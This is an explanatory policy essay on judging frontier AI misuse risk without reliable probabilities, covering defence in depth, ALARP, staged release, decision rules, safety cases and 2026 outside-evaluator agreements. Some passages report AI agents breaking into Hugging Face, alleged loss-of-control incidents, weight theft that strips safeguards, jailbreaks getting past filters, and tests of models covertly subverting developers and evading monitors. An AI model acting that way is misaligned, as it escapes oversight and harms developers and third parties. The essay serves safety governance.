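Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call the multiplication argument "simplistic". They think that engineers can at best gain modest confidence in independence, or find signs that it is absent. Banks had a similar problem in 2008. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) recounts the Bank of England's finding that sophisticated risk models had failed to account properly for extreme events and for links between risks, and had given false assurance.

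Nuclear plants use layers of protection without relying on multiplying the layers' failure probabilities together. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, one system runs the plant, a second intervenes to keep it within safe limits, and a third shuts it down if it exceeds them. Engineers build the shutdown system to meet the safety goal by itself. The other two reduce the chance that the plant will need an emergency shutdown, which is disruptive and expensive.

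AI developers have no safeguard against misuse equivalent to a reactor's shutdown system. A simple device can measure a reactor's temperature, but a filter that recognises disguised questions about dangerous biology must be nearly as good at interpreting text as the model itself. Filters therefore tend to be AI models too, often with similar training and similar weaknesses. Safeguards that work in different ways are less likely to fail together. For example, an identity check does not depend on how a customer words a question, and a company that sells synthetic DNA can refuse a suspicious order regardless of what advice the buyer got from a chatbot.

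Counting a developer's layers of protection against misuse can overstate its safety, because some events remove many layers at once. A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters, account checks or monitoring. Only the model's training to refuse remains, and the thief can remove much of that with further training.

A checkable version of the requirement would have the developer switch off each layer in turn and show that the rest still withstand the design basis threat. The developer would also have to test all the layers together against people searching for a shared weakness. These tests would show whether the model's safety depends on a single filter, though they would not produce a trustworthy overall failure rate.

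Extra layers also block more legitimate questions. If each of three layers wrongly blocks a different 1% of legitimate biology questions, researchers get no answer to about 3% of their questions. A developer under pressure from customers may then loosen all three layers at the same time.

### As low as reasonably practicable

The ALARP duty requires a company to take every safety measure it could take unless it has a good enough reason to leave one out. In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner killed when an underground road collapsed, the English Court of Appeal held that an employer may omit a precaution only if the money, time or trouble it requires is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The employer must show that this is so. The company in the footbridge example therefore had to strengthen the supports even though the benefit was worth only half the cost.

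Suppose a monitoring system costs a developer £2 million a year and would prevent half of all catastrophes, each of which would cause £10 billion of damage. An ordinary cost-benefit test would require the system if the annual chance of a catastrophe without it were above one in 2,500. The law sets no fixed ratio for gross disproportion, but if a regulator required precautions costing up to ten times their benefit, the developer would need the system at any chance above one in 25,000. A developer that couldn't show the chance was lower would have to install it. Uncertainty about the risk therefore strengthens the case for the precaution, whereas under a numerical target a developer might use the same uncertainty to argue that it had complied.

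Companies can often choose safety measures without estimating the probability of harm. British regulators expect a company to start with established good practice for its type of work and do more where that is reasonably practicable. A sawmill owner does not need to estimate how often injuries occur before fitting a guard to a saw, because every competent sawmill has one. For AI, measures such as encrypting model weights, keeping records of access and testing in isolated environments cost so little compared with the possible harm that a developer would struggle to justify leaving them out.

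The duty is harder to apply to safeguards against biological misuse, where good practice is still new. Developers have little to compare their safeguards with except those of other developers, and if all of them adopt the same weak filter, it starts to look like good practice. A regulator could reduce this problem by comparing filters itself and treating the best affordable one as the standard. It would have to repeat the comparison often, because attackers adapt.

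Costs are also difficult to judge. The monitoring system has a price, but the largest cost of many safety measures comes from delay. If a developer includes lost revenue in the cost of testing for three more months, almost any such delay could seem grossly disproportionate. A regulator would have to decide whether lost revenue counts, and whether it still counts when a competitor would earn the money instead.

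Di Francesco and colleagues, some of whom work for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, point out that caution can also harm the public. Existing practice has its own risks, so refusing a better tool can leave people in more danger. This matters for AI models that help defenders find software flaws or doctors make diagnoses. A developer should be able to include such benefits in its case if it supports them with evidence as good as it would need for the risks.

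ALARP by itself never requires a company to stop. A company that adopts the best safeguards it can afford has done everything reasonably practicable, even if a one in 50 chance of mass deaths each year remains. British nuclear regulation avoids this result by also setting an upper limit on risk, and an AI regulator would need a similar limit.

### Staged and reversible release

Developers often learn how people misuse a model only after its release. A regulator could require them to begin with a small group of users and expand access in steps that they can reverse. As Zhang explains, a developer that runs a model on its own computers can update its filters, watch how people use it, cancel accounts or shut the model down.

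The developer needs to decide beforehand what would make it stop. The IAEA suggests something similar for nuclear sites, a set of threat levels with extra security measures already assigned to each. For an AI model, the plan might look like this:

| Stage | Who has access | What triggers a return to the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 vetted organisations for six weeks | Any jailbreak that works on most dangerous questions |
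| 2 | 10,000 customers with verified identities for three months | The same, or a backlog of more than 24 hours in reviewing serious alerts |
| 3 | The public | The same, or evidence that a user came close to causing serious harm |

A return from stage 1 would mean withdrawing the model altogether. Staff can observe each trigger, and none requires a risk estimate. The plan should also set a deadline and name the person who must act, since withdrawing a popular product is expensive and managers will look for reasons to wait.

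Six weeks without an incident in an early stage would be almost no evidence of how many attackers will appear later. If one user in 100,000 intends mass harm, a group of 1,000 ordinary users has only about a 1% chance of including such a person, and a group of vetted organisations has a lower chance. The early stages are useful for finding faults in filters and monitoring, particularly if the developer pays some of the first users to look for them.

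Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking how much harm a bad decision could do before anyone notices, and whether anyone could then recover from it. For AI misuse, this depends on how long an attacker needs the model. If making a weapon takes three months of regular advice and the developer detects suspicious use within a week, cancelling the account could prevent the attack, but it would be too late if the attacker needed only one answer.

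A developer cannot undo the publication of a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies. It must therefore have all the evidence it needs before it publishes. It can delay publication by first offering the model on its own computers. Zhang cites an estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year, which is roughly how long defenders have to prepare if the most capable developers do not publish their weights.

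Staged release also protects poorly when the first failure could be catastrophic. Bloomfield and Rushby accept learning by doing with a new technology as long as society can tolerate some failures, but not if the harms could be irreversible. They think similar methods could still provide early warnings by detecting near misses before a system reaches a critical stage. Like the near-miss reports under the EU Code, this is more promising for cyberattacks than for biological attacks.

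### Break-even probabilities

A developer that can't estimate a probability may still be able to work out how high it would have to be to change the decision. Suppose a developer can release a model to everyone, to a restricted group, or not at all. In the catastrophic case, capable attackers are ready to use the model for mass harm, and restricting access prevents most of the damage. The numbers are invented and measure benefits and harms in the same unit.

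| | Ordinary case | Catastrophic case |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | 10 | −1,000 |
| Restricted release | 6 | −100 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 |

If the catastrophic case has probability *p*, full release has an expected value of 10(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*, or 10 − 1,010*p*. Restricted release has an expected value of 6(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 6 − 106*p*. Full release is better than restricted release only if *p* is below 4/904, or about 0.44%. Restricted release is better than holding back only if *p* is below 6/106, or about 5.7%.

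The developer now needs to know only which of three ranges contains the probability. If one expert says 1%, another 2% and a third 5%, they disagree by a factor of five, but all should favour restricted release. Research to settle their disagreement would not change the decision.

Di Francesco and colleagues give a real engineering example, a comparison of ways to check X-ray images of welds. One option was for a human inspector to check every image, at £350 each. Another was a hybrid in which the inspector checks only the images where an AI classifier reports a serious defect. If cracking were the only kind of defect, the hybrid would be the better choice overall when more than 87.2% of welds were sound. A builder who knew that at least nine welds in ten were sound could then choose the hybrid without knowing the exact share. The calculation assumes that the inspector never makes a mistake,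 which favours the human.

A rough bound is not always enough to choose between the options. The earlier worked estimate of biological misuse had a 90% range of 0.00016 to 0.3 catastrophes a year, or an annual probability of about 0.02% to 26%. That range includes both break-even points, so it leaves all three options open. The developer would at least know to investigate next whether anything could rule out probabilities above 5.7%.

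People could also dispute the values in the table. If the catastrophe were ten times worse under both kinds of release, the break-even points would fall to about 0.04% and 0.6%, and all three experts would favour holding back. A developer should therefore publish the values it used and show how far each could change without changing the decision.

### Worst-case rules and robust decisions

Some decision rules do not use probabilities. Under maximin, a developer picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the table, the worst outcomes are −1,000 for full release, −100 for restricted release and 0 for holding back, so a developer following maximin would hold the model back. This would be true even if restricted release gained 6,000 in the ordinary case, because the rule compares only worst outcomes.

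Minimax regret takes lost benefits into account. Regret is the difference between what an option yields and what the best option would have yielded in the same case. Holding back has a regret of 10 in the ordinary case and 0 in the catastrophic one. Restricted release has regrets of 4 and 100, and full release has regrets of 0 and 1,000. Under this rule, the developer chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret, which is again to hold back. But if restrictions limited the loss in the catastrophic case to 5, restricted release would have a maximum regret of 5, and the developer would choose it under minimax regret but still hold back under maximin.

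Robust decision making looks for an option that does reasonably well under all plausible assumptions, even if it is not the best under any one of them. An analyst might calculate the expected value of each option for several probabilities of the catastrophic case:

| | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 9.0 | −0.1 | −40.5 | −91.0 |
| Restricted release | 5.9 | 4.9 | 0.7 | −4.6 |
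| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Restricted release is at most 4.6 worse than the best option in any column. Holding back can be 9 worse, and full release 91 worse. An analyst who considers this whole range plausible would probably recommend restricted release, although under both worst-case rules the developer would hold the model back. If a probability of 20% were also plausible, restricted release could be 15 worse than holding back, and the recommendation would change. The analyst still has to choose a range, and a developer that wants to release its model has a reason to choose a narrow one.

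The method is most useful when it leads to a better option. In the table, restricted release does badly only if the chance that attackers are ready is above about 1 in 18. The developer could watch for signs that they are, such as a rise in serious attempts to get around its filters, and decide in advance to withdraw the model if those signs appear. That would not help if the first successful attack came without warning.

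Critics object that worst-case rules would forbid almost everything. The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1975 that someone who followed maximin could never cross a road, since a car might hit them. Applied to AI, the rule could forbid even a harmless translation program if anyone could imagine a chain of events leading from it to a disaster. It can also rule out every option, because even holding a model back has a worst case. For example, attackers might use another company's model while defenders go without this one. If that outcome were worth −150 instead of 0, maximin would select restricted release instead.

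Defenders of precaution reply that the rule applies only in special circumstances. The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin reasonable when probabilities are unreliable, when people care little about what they could gain above the guaranteed minimum, and when the other options could have outcomes they could hardly accept. Crossing a road does not qualify, because people know roughly how dangerous it is. The choice between full and restricted release comes closer, since a developer that restricts release gives up a gain of 4 to avoid an additional loss of 900. Holding back is a more doubtful case, because the public would also lose the remaining 6, which might include new medicines.

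Even this limited rule needs a way to exclude far-fetched disasters, or the translation program would still fail it. A regulator could require a plausible account of each step from the model to the harm, with evidence that the model can carry out its steps and that someone exists who could carry out the others. Deciding whether the account is plausible still involves judging likelihood, but people can do that without choosing between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000.

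## Safety cases and independent assessment

A developer that uses several of these methods might have to follow a published encryption standard, compare its new model with an older one, and pay testers to attack its filters. Someone still has to show from the combined results that the model is acceptably safe. Engineers usually make this argument in a safety case.

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. Other industries followed after a series of accidents, when critics complained that companies had little reason to examine the safety of the whole system if they only had to obey design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers and regulators could use the method for AI.

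### The parts of the argument

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The objective states what must be true for the system to be safe enough. The argument explains why it is true, and the evidence supports the argument. The scope states the conditions under which the case holds, such as who can use the model and which safeguards are running. In their sample case, the scope allows for a year of improvements in the prompts and tools that people use with the model. After that, the developer must write a new case.

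Engineers usually arrange the argument as a tree. They put the objective at the top as a claim and divide it into narrower subclaims until evidence can support each one directly. At every division, they must explain why the subclaims together establish the claim above them. They also record "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false or a piece of evidence might be misleading, and either answer each one or admit that it remains.

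The top claim of a safety case has to be about the outcome. A claim about process, such as "We ran every test in our safety framework", could be true of a dangerous model. A developer that relies on its framework must therefore also justify it, for example by explaining why a model below the capability thresholds is safe enough to release.

### A short case for biological misuse

Suppose a developer wants to offer a model to the public through its own service. Its top claim is that the model will not unacceptably increase the risk of a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people. It has chosen a design basis threat, and it divides the claim according to the ways an attacker could get help from the model:

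| What the attacker does | Subclaim | Support | A doubt to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steals the weights and runs the model without safeguards | The specified attackers cannot steal the weights | Code of practice: the developer follows established rules on encryption and access | An employee might help the thief |
| Asks questions that the safeguards allow | The permitted answers help no more than the previous model's | Reference system: experts compare both models' answers to the same questions | The new model might be better at joining harmless steps into a plan |
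| Gets past the safeguards | The specified attackers get useful answers to no more than two of 100 dangerous questions | Test result: hired teams tried for six months | Another team might find a method that these teams missed |

The developer also has to justify how it divided the safety case into branches. If it switches off the filters for trusted laboratories, the case needs a fourth branch, because an attacker could join one of those laboratories.

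An assessor could accept every row and still reject the top claim, because the table covers only attackers up to a stated strength. Buhl and colleagues' sample objective requires the probability of an event with at least 1,000 deaths to be below 10⁻⁷ a year. If one stronger team a year tried to misuse the model, and one attempt in 1,000 caused such an event only because of the model's help, the probability would be 10⁻³ a year, or 10,000 times the limit. Nobody knows whether one team a year and one attempt in 1,000 are close to the true figures.

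More evidence of the same kind would not fill this gap. The developer can instead use the three subclaims to support a narrower top claim, that the model gives no significant extra help to any attacker up to the specified strength. But somebody then has to decide whether protection against those attackers is enough, and whether the previous model's risk was acceptable. A good safety case states both decisions so that a regulator or the public can dispute them.

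### How safe, and how sure

An assessor of a safety case judges both how safe the system is and how confident they are in that conclusion. People often confuse the two. "Moderate risk" might mean that the assessor has good evidence of a moderate danger, or that the danger looks small but the evidence is poor.

For example, an assessor might be 99% sure that one developer's filter misses no more than one dangerous request in 1,000, but only 70% sure that another's misses no more than one in a million. If either claim is wrong, the assessor doesn't know how many dangerous requests that filter misses, and in the worst case it misses all of them. Assuming the worst case, the assessor should expect the first filter to miss up to about 1.1% of dangerous requests (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01) and the second up to about 30%, even though the second filter's claimed miss rate is a thousand times lower.

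The worst case is unlikely, so these figures are too pessimistic as forecasts. But they show that as claims get stricter, doubt about the argument soon matters more than the claimed failure rate. An assessor who used this reasoning to support a rate of one in a million would need their doubt to be below one in a million too, and nobody can be that sure of an argument about an AI model.

Bloomfield and Rushby assess confidence in a safety case by asking whether the argument is logically sound, how probable the evidence makes each claim, whether the case survives a deliberate search for doubts, and how much harm could result if the remaining doubts prove correct. They aim for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that the assessor does not expect any credible new information to reverse the decision. This standard is demanding for an AI model because users may discover a new jailbreak soon after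 the assessment.

Doubts about individual subclaims also add up. If an assessor is 90% sure of each of the three subclaims in the table, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all three are true is only about 73%.

If the assessor is sure that a filter is weak, the developer should improve it. If the filter seems strong but the assessor is unsure, the developer should look for better evidence, preferably of a different kind, and restrict access in the meantime.

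### The burden of proof

Buhl and colleagues treat a system as unsafe until its developer argues convincingly that it is safe. In *Affirmative Safety* (2024), Wasil, Clymer and colleagues similarly propose that regulators set limits on risk and that developers show they stay within those limits. Technical evidence could include tests of a model's behaviour, studies of its internal workings and records of its training. Organisational evidence could cover the developer's security, safety culture and ability to respond to an emergency.

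The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. If critics have to show that a model is dangerous, the developer may release it after an inconclusive test, whereas a developer that has to show the model is safe must delay the release. This matters a great deal for catastrophic misuse, where most evidence is inconclusive.

Applied literally, with an objective like 10⁻⁷ a year, this burden would probably stop every frontier model. Some people would welcome that, but a regulator that does not intend it must also decide how strong the proof has to be. Buhl and colleagues expect the developer's argument to change as models improve. A developer can argue that a weak model cannot cause catastrophic harm, but for a stronger model it must argue that its safeguards work or that the model will not use its dangerous abilities. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how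 to reliably assure the safety of much more dangerous systems.

OpenAI has since proposed that developers across the industry should have to show that they have adequate safeguards at each of a series of thresholds before building more capable AI (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). It wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model, but has not said where the threshold should be or how a developer would pass.

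### Safety cases at the developers

Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, a model that had reached a critical capability level could go into general release only after a company governance body found the model's safety case adequate.

OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, though OpenAI doubted that such a case could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

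The case should cover how the training discourages bad behaviour, how the developer contains the model, and how it monitors the run. The Chinese journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the review that follows:

1. Another member of the team writes a dissenting report, which looks for holes in the case and gives a separate assessment of the risk. The training team must respond.
2. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
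3. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.
4. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company starts a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

The veto and the automatic pause are valuable because neither requires a numerical estimate of risk. But the people with a veto work for the company, and the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use or release of the finished model, as The Indian Express noted. OpenAI now uses safety cases but does not seem to have published a complete one, so outsiders cannot yet judge how closely these cases follow the guidelines. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was unsure that the plan would be enough but thought it would be "miles ahead" of current practice if fully implemented.

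### Arguing towards a conclusion

The person who writes a safety case knows what it is supposed to prove, and may look mainly for evidence that supports it. This happened with the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger. The people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Engineers call the result "paper safety", a document that only confirms what everyone already believed.

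The usual remedy is to have somebody argue the other side. OpenAI does this internally with a dissenting report, though a dissenter outside the company's chain of command would be better. Other researchers have suggested that a reviewer should read a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Their objection is a reason to look at why the ministry rejected risk cases, but it doesn't show that an opposing argument would be useless for AI.

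The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has a broader worry that writing safety cases has bad effects on how people reason, and he thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that safety engineers write the case in order to collect evidence about risk throughout a project. Both could be right, since a team that starts its safety case a week before release has little time to do anything except defend the model.

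### Borrowing the name without the method

Feakins and colleagues direct most of their criticism at the safety cases that AI researchers have sketched so far. These mostly concern the moment a model is released, and the argument is roughly that tests have found nothing dangerous. Aerospace engineers, by contrast, justify an aircraft's safety by explaining the decisions they made throughout its design, and testing is only one part of the case. An AI developer could similarly explain how it chose training data to limit a model's knowledge of weapons, and keep revising its case until it withdraws the model.

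The paper also finds gaps in the arguments. In one published sketch, the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on test results, with no explanation of why those results are sufficient. The case needs that explanation because tests can miss some of a model's capabilities.

The main argument for using safety cases for AI is that they have worked in other industries. Feakins and colleagues argue convincingly that this reasoning fails if AI developers adopt the name but none of the methods. The success of safety cases in other industries is also not well established. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that they work, although most practitioners believe they do.

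### Confidence that nobody has justified

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers have long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, published a more fundamental objection, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, writing for themselves and not for the institute as a whole, reviewed five companies' frameworks from 2023 to early 2025. They found that the companies listed the dangers they could foresee and planned a response to each, but that none estimated the chance that it had overlooked a dangerous ability, that its tests would miss one, or that its safeguards would fail.

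They argue that by leaving these out, the companies imply that any unlisted risk is small enough to ignore. They give the example of Anthropic, which left highly persuasive models out of its framework because nobody understood the danger well enough. Yet in the same framework, Anthropic promised a compelling case that no danger outside its evaluations carried substantial risk, and not understanding a danger is hardly evidence that it is small.

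Collman and colleagues want each company to publish numbers for its total risk, the reliability of its safeguards and the residual risk it will accept, even if the numbers are guesses. They respond to the objection that critics would dispute the numbers by saying that this is largely the reason to publish them. They say NASA often publishes both its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the levels at which it would stop.

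Disclosing a risk estimate would be useful even if its range were as wide as the one in the earlier worked estimate for biological misuse. A company that published that range would have to explain why it was releasing a model when its own estimate included one catastrophe every three years. The objection that the guesses would be unreliable, and that companies would have every reason to guess low, applies only to using the numbers as requirements.

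Part of the objection also applies when no numbers are used. A developer can be required to argue that its list of dangers is long enough, describe how it searches for new ones, and state what it would do if it had missed one. Anthropic's more recent Risk Reports partly do this by discussing misalignment that the company might not have noticed.

### What an assessor can check without a risk figure

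An independent assessor can examine a safety case much as a railway assessor examines a company's hazard record. In the biological example, the assessor would first check whether each route suits the hazard. If the new model can operate laboratory software by itself and the previous one could only answer questions, comparing their answers misses the main difference.

Each route also has conditions that the assessor can check. One is whether the developer encrypts all copies of the weights, including those on researchers' test machines. Others are whether the previous model had its own full assessment, and whether the hired teams had the time, money and accounts that the design basis threat specifies.

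Third, the assessor checks whether the evidence supports the claim. Suppose the hired teams obtained 5,000 answers that the developer's graders marked as useless to an attacker. The assessor regrades a random 300 and agrees with the graders every time. By the rule of three, the assessor can be 95% confident that the graders were wrong about no more than 1% of the answers. But 1% of 5,000 is 50 answers, which could easily exceed a limit of two questions in 100. The assessor would need to grade many more, or start with the answers that look most suspicious.

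Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, would have auditors examine the whole company as well as its models, since harm can also come from models that the company uses only internally. Auditors would see non-public information such as training processes, records of decisions and the allocation of computing power, and would interview staff. The paper describes four levels of assurance:

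- Level 1 is the best of current practice, and the paper recommends it as a starting point for all frontier AI.
- Level 2 gives auditors more access and relies less on the company's word. The paper proposes it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

These levels describe confidence, not safety. A level 4 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a company's safeguards are poor.

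Brundage and colleagues also want every audit to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and they want those conclusions to lapse when the conditions change. Otherwise a developer could cite a March audit to support a model that it gave new tools in May.

### What outside evaluators saw in 2026

The three investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, two from METR and one from another nonprofit, initially had two days on OpenAI's premises. Later visits brought the total to six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The investigators had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

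Access improved in the autumn, after Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with access similar to an employee's. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the terms. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations in November.

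| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices; six staff with company computers and office space | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of the August Risk Report | Needs approval to publish |
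| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, over four months | Cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, including safety case documents, over six weeks | Cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
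| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's assignment shows how an outsider can test a safety case without estimating a probability. Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that models do not attempt it in demanding tests, that they have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. One clear counterexample would refute any of these claims.

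The strongest right to publish is the one METR has at Anthropic. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. METR may also publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material, so readers can at least learn that something important is missing.

Mowshowitz thinks the arrangements at OpenAI fall well short of what Altman promised. He notes that the evaluators cannot use the company's internal messaging system, that OpenAI limits whom they can talk to, and that none of the four evaluators checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges there were 80 incidents involving a loss of control. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027.

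Some limits are reasonable, because an evaluator that published a working jailbreak for biological questions would help attackers, and companies have trade secrets to protect. But developers choose their evaluators and negotiate terms with each one separately, so an organisation that asks for too much may lose the work to one that asks for less. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard terms, disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and a public body that audits the auditors.

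None of these agreements appears to let an evaluator stop a release. Railway assessors have no such power either, but a railway company that disagrees with its assessor must justify the disagreement in writing. AI developers could accept the same duty without waiting for a law or better estimates of risk.
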